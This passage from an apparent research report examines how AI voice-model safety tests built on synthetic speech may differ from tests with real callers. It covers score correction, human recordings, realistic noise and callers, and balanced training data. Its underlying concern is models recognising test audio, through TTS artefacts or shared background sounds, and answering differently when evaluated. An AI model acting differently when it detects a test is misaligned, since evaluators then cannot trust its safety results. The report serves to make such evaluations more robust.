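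Suppose a model refuses 92% of 5,000 synthetic requests, and on the subset it refuses 88% of human requests and 91% of synthetic ones. Subtracting the three-point difference from 92% gives a corrected score of 89%. This is a simple version of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few measurements that are hard to get with many that are easy to get. The margin of error comes mostly from the subset, so a small subset can reveal a ten-point error but not a one-point error. Even with *VoxMind*'s 150 pairs, the seven-point gap on the first measure could be anything from about half a point to 14 points, if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

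### Recording people and using real conversations

Using human speakers for a whole test is practical for some purposes. Gosai and colleagues collected 15 hours of speech for Audio MultiChallenge and left the background sound in. Contributors also had to keep talking to a model until it failed, then write the marking criteria. Trained reviewers and independent auditors checked the results.

Human recordings can still sound like test material. Varadhan and colleagues warn that the human recordings in many TTS evaluations are so monotonous that listeners often mistake them for synthetic speech. Giving speakers a goal instead of a script, as Gosai and colleagues did, should help, but then the words vary and testers lose the matched comparison. They could recover it by transcribing what the speakers said and making TTS versions from the transcripts. For safety tests, speakers would also have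 to agree to be recorded saying harmful things and, if the testers want clones, to have their voices copied.

Recordings from consenting users are the most realistic source of test audio. OpenAI already uses them for GPT-Live, and a company with many users can collect more audio than benchmark developers could. But the company has to remove personal details, which may leave audible gaps, and people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't. Serious misuse is also rare, so the recordings may contain few examples of what testers most want to measure. Outside researchers usually can't get the recordings, which makes the results hard to check.

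A developer could make TTS versions of the conversations in this audio and run both the original and TTS versions through the model. Both versions would have the same words, unlike OpenAI's two existing sets of prompts.

### Making synthetic callers more realistic

Several recent benchmarks add the sounds of ordinary calls to TTS. *τ-Voice* gives its simulated callers seven voices with different accents and adds traffic noise, barking dogs, coughs, dropped audio and telephone compression. *EVA-Bench* (2026) offers eight kinds of background noise, including a crying baby and an airport gate, and can imitate a bad internet connection. *Audio2Tool* (2026), which tests tool use, clones the voices of varied speakers with two TTS engines and mixes in car and room noise.

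Conditions like these affect scores. Voice assistants from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% of the *τ-Voice* tasks with clear American voices and no interruptions, but 26% to 38% in the realistic setting. Accents lowered scores the most overall, though they barely affected Google's assistant. Ray and colleagues can switch each factor on separately, so their system would be a good base for comparing TTS voices. Their tests don't include human callers, so the results don't show whether the realistic setting makes the assistants behave more as they would with real callers.

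Tuncer and colleagues offer some evidence on that point from speech recognition. They measured how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's error rate as accurately as a synthetic test set. A set in a stock XTTS-v2 voice was as accurate as 9 real recordings. Adding generic noise raised this to 15, and copying the channel of the real recordings raised it to 45. But for Chatterbox, whose stock voice was already about as hard to recognise as real speech, copying the channel lowered the number from 56 to 26. The best combination, Chatterbox clones with the real channel, was as accurate as 122 recordings, though the uncertainty range was wide, from 49 to 239.

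Testers should copy the acoustics of their own users' calls if they can, and check the result against some real recordings. Adding noise takes almost no effort, but it can make a model mishear a request, and that alone may change the refusal rate. Noise also doesn't remove the traces of synthesis. If every tester uses the same few café recordings, those recordings could also become a sign of a test.

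Some systems change how the caller talks. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), Google's Gemini Live plays a calm or angry customer, so the voice comes from a conversational model that responds to what the assistant says. *SpokenUS* (2026) adds hesitations and emotion to synthetic dialogues, and raters found the results more convincing than plain TTS from the same engine. A more natural caller leaves fewer clues in the wording and delivery. But human ratings don't measure what a speech model can detect, and artefacts that listeners can't hear may remain.

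### Changing the training data

Developers can also weaken the link between voice and testing during training, by using synthetic voices for plenty of ordinary requests and human recordings for some of the requests that a model should refuse. The voice would then be a poor predictor of which answer earns a reward. This would take little extra work for developers who already make training data with TTS, except that someone would have to record the harmful requests.

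The evidence for balanced training is indirect. Voxtral's developers added questions spoken by people to its training after it had handled human speech badly, and Xiao and Dang reduced their detector's false alarms by processing genuine and synthetic clips in similar ways. Neither result concerns refusals or suspicion of a test. Balanced training also wouldn't stop a model from recognising a test by its words, and outside testers can't use it. They can still ask developers how the training data divides human and synthetic speech between harmful and harmless requests, which would show where a matched comparison is most needed.
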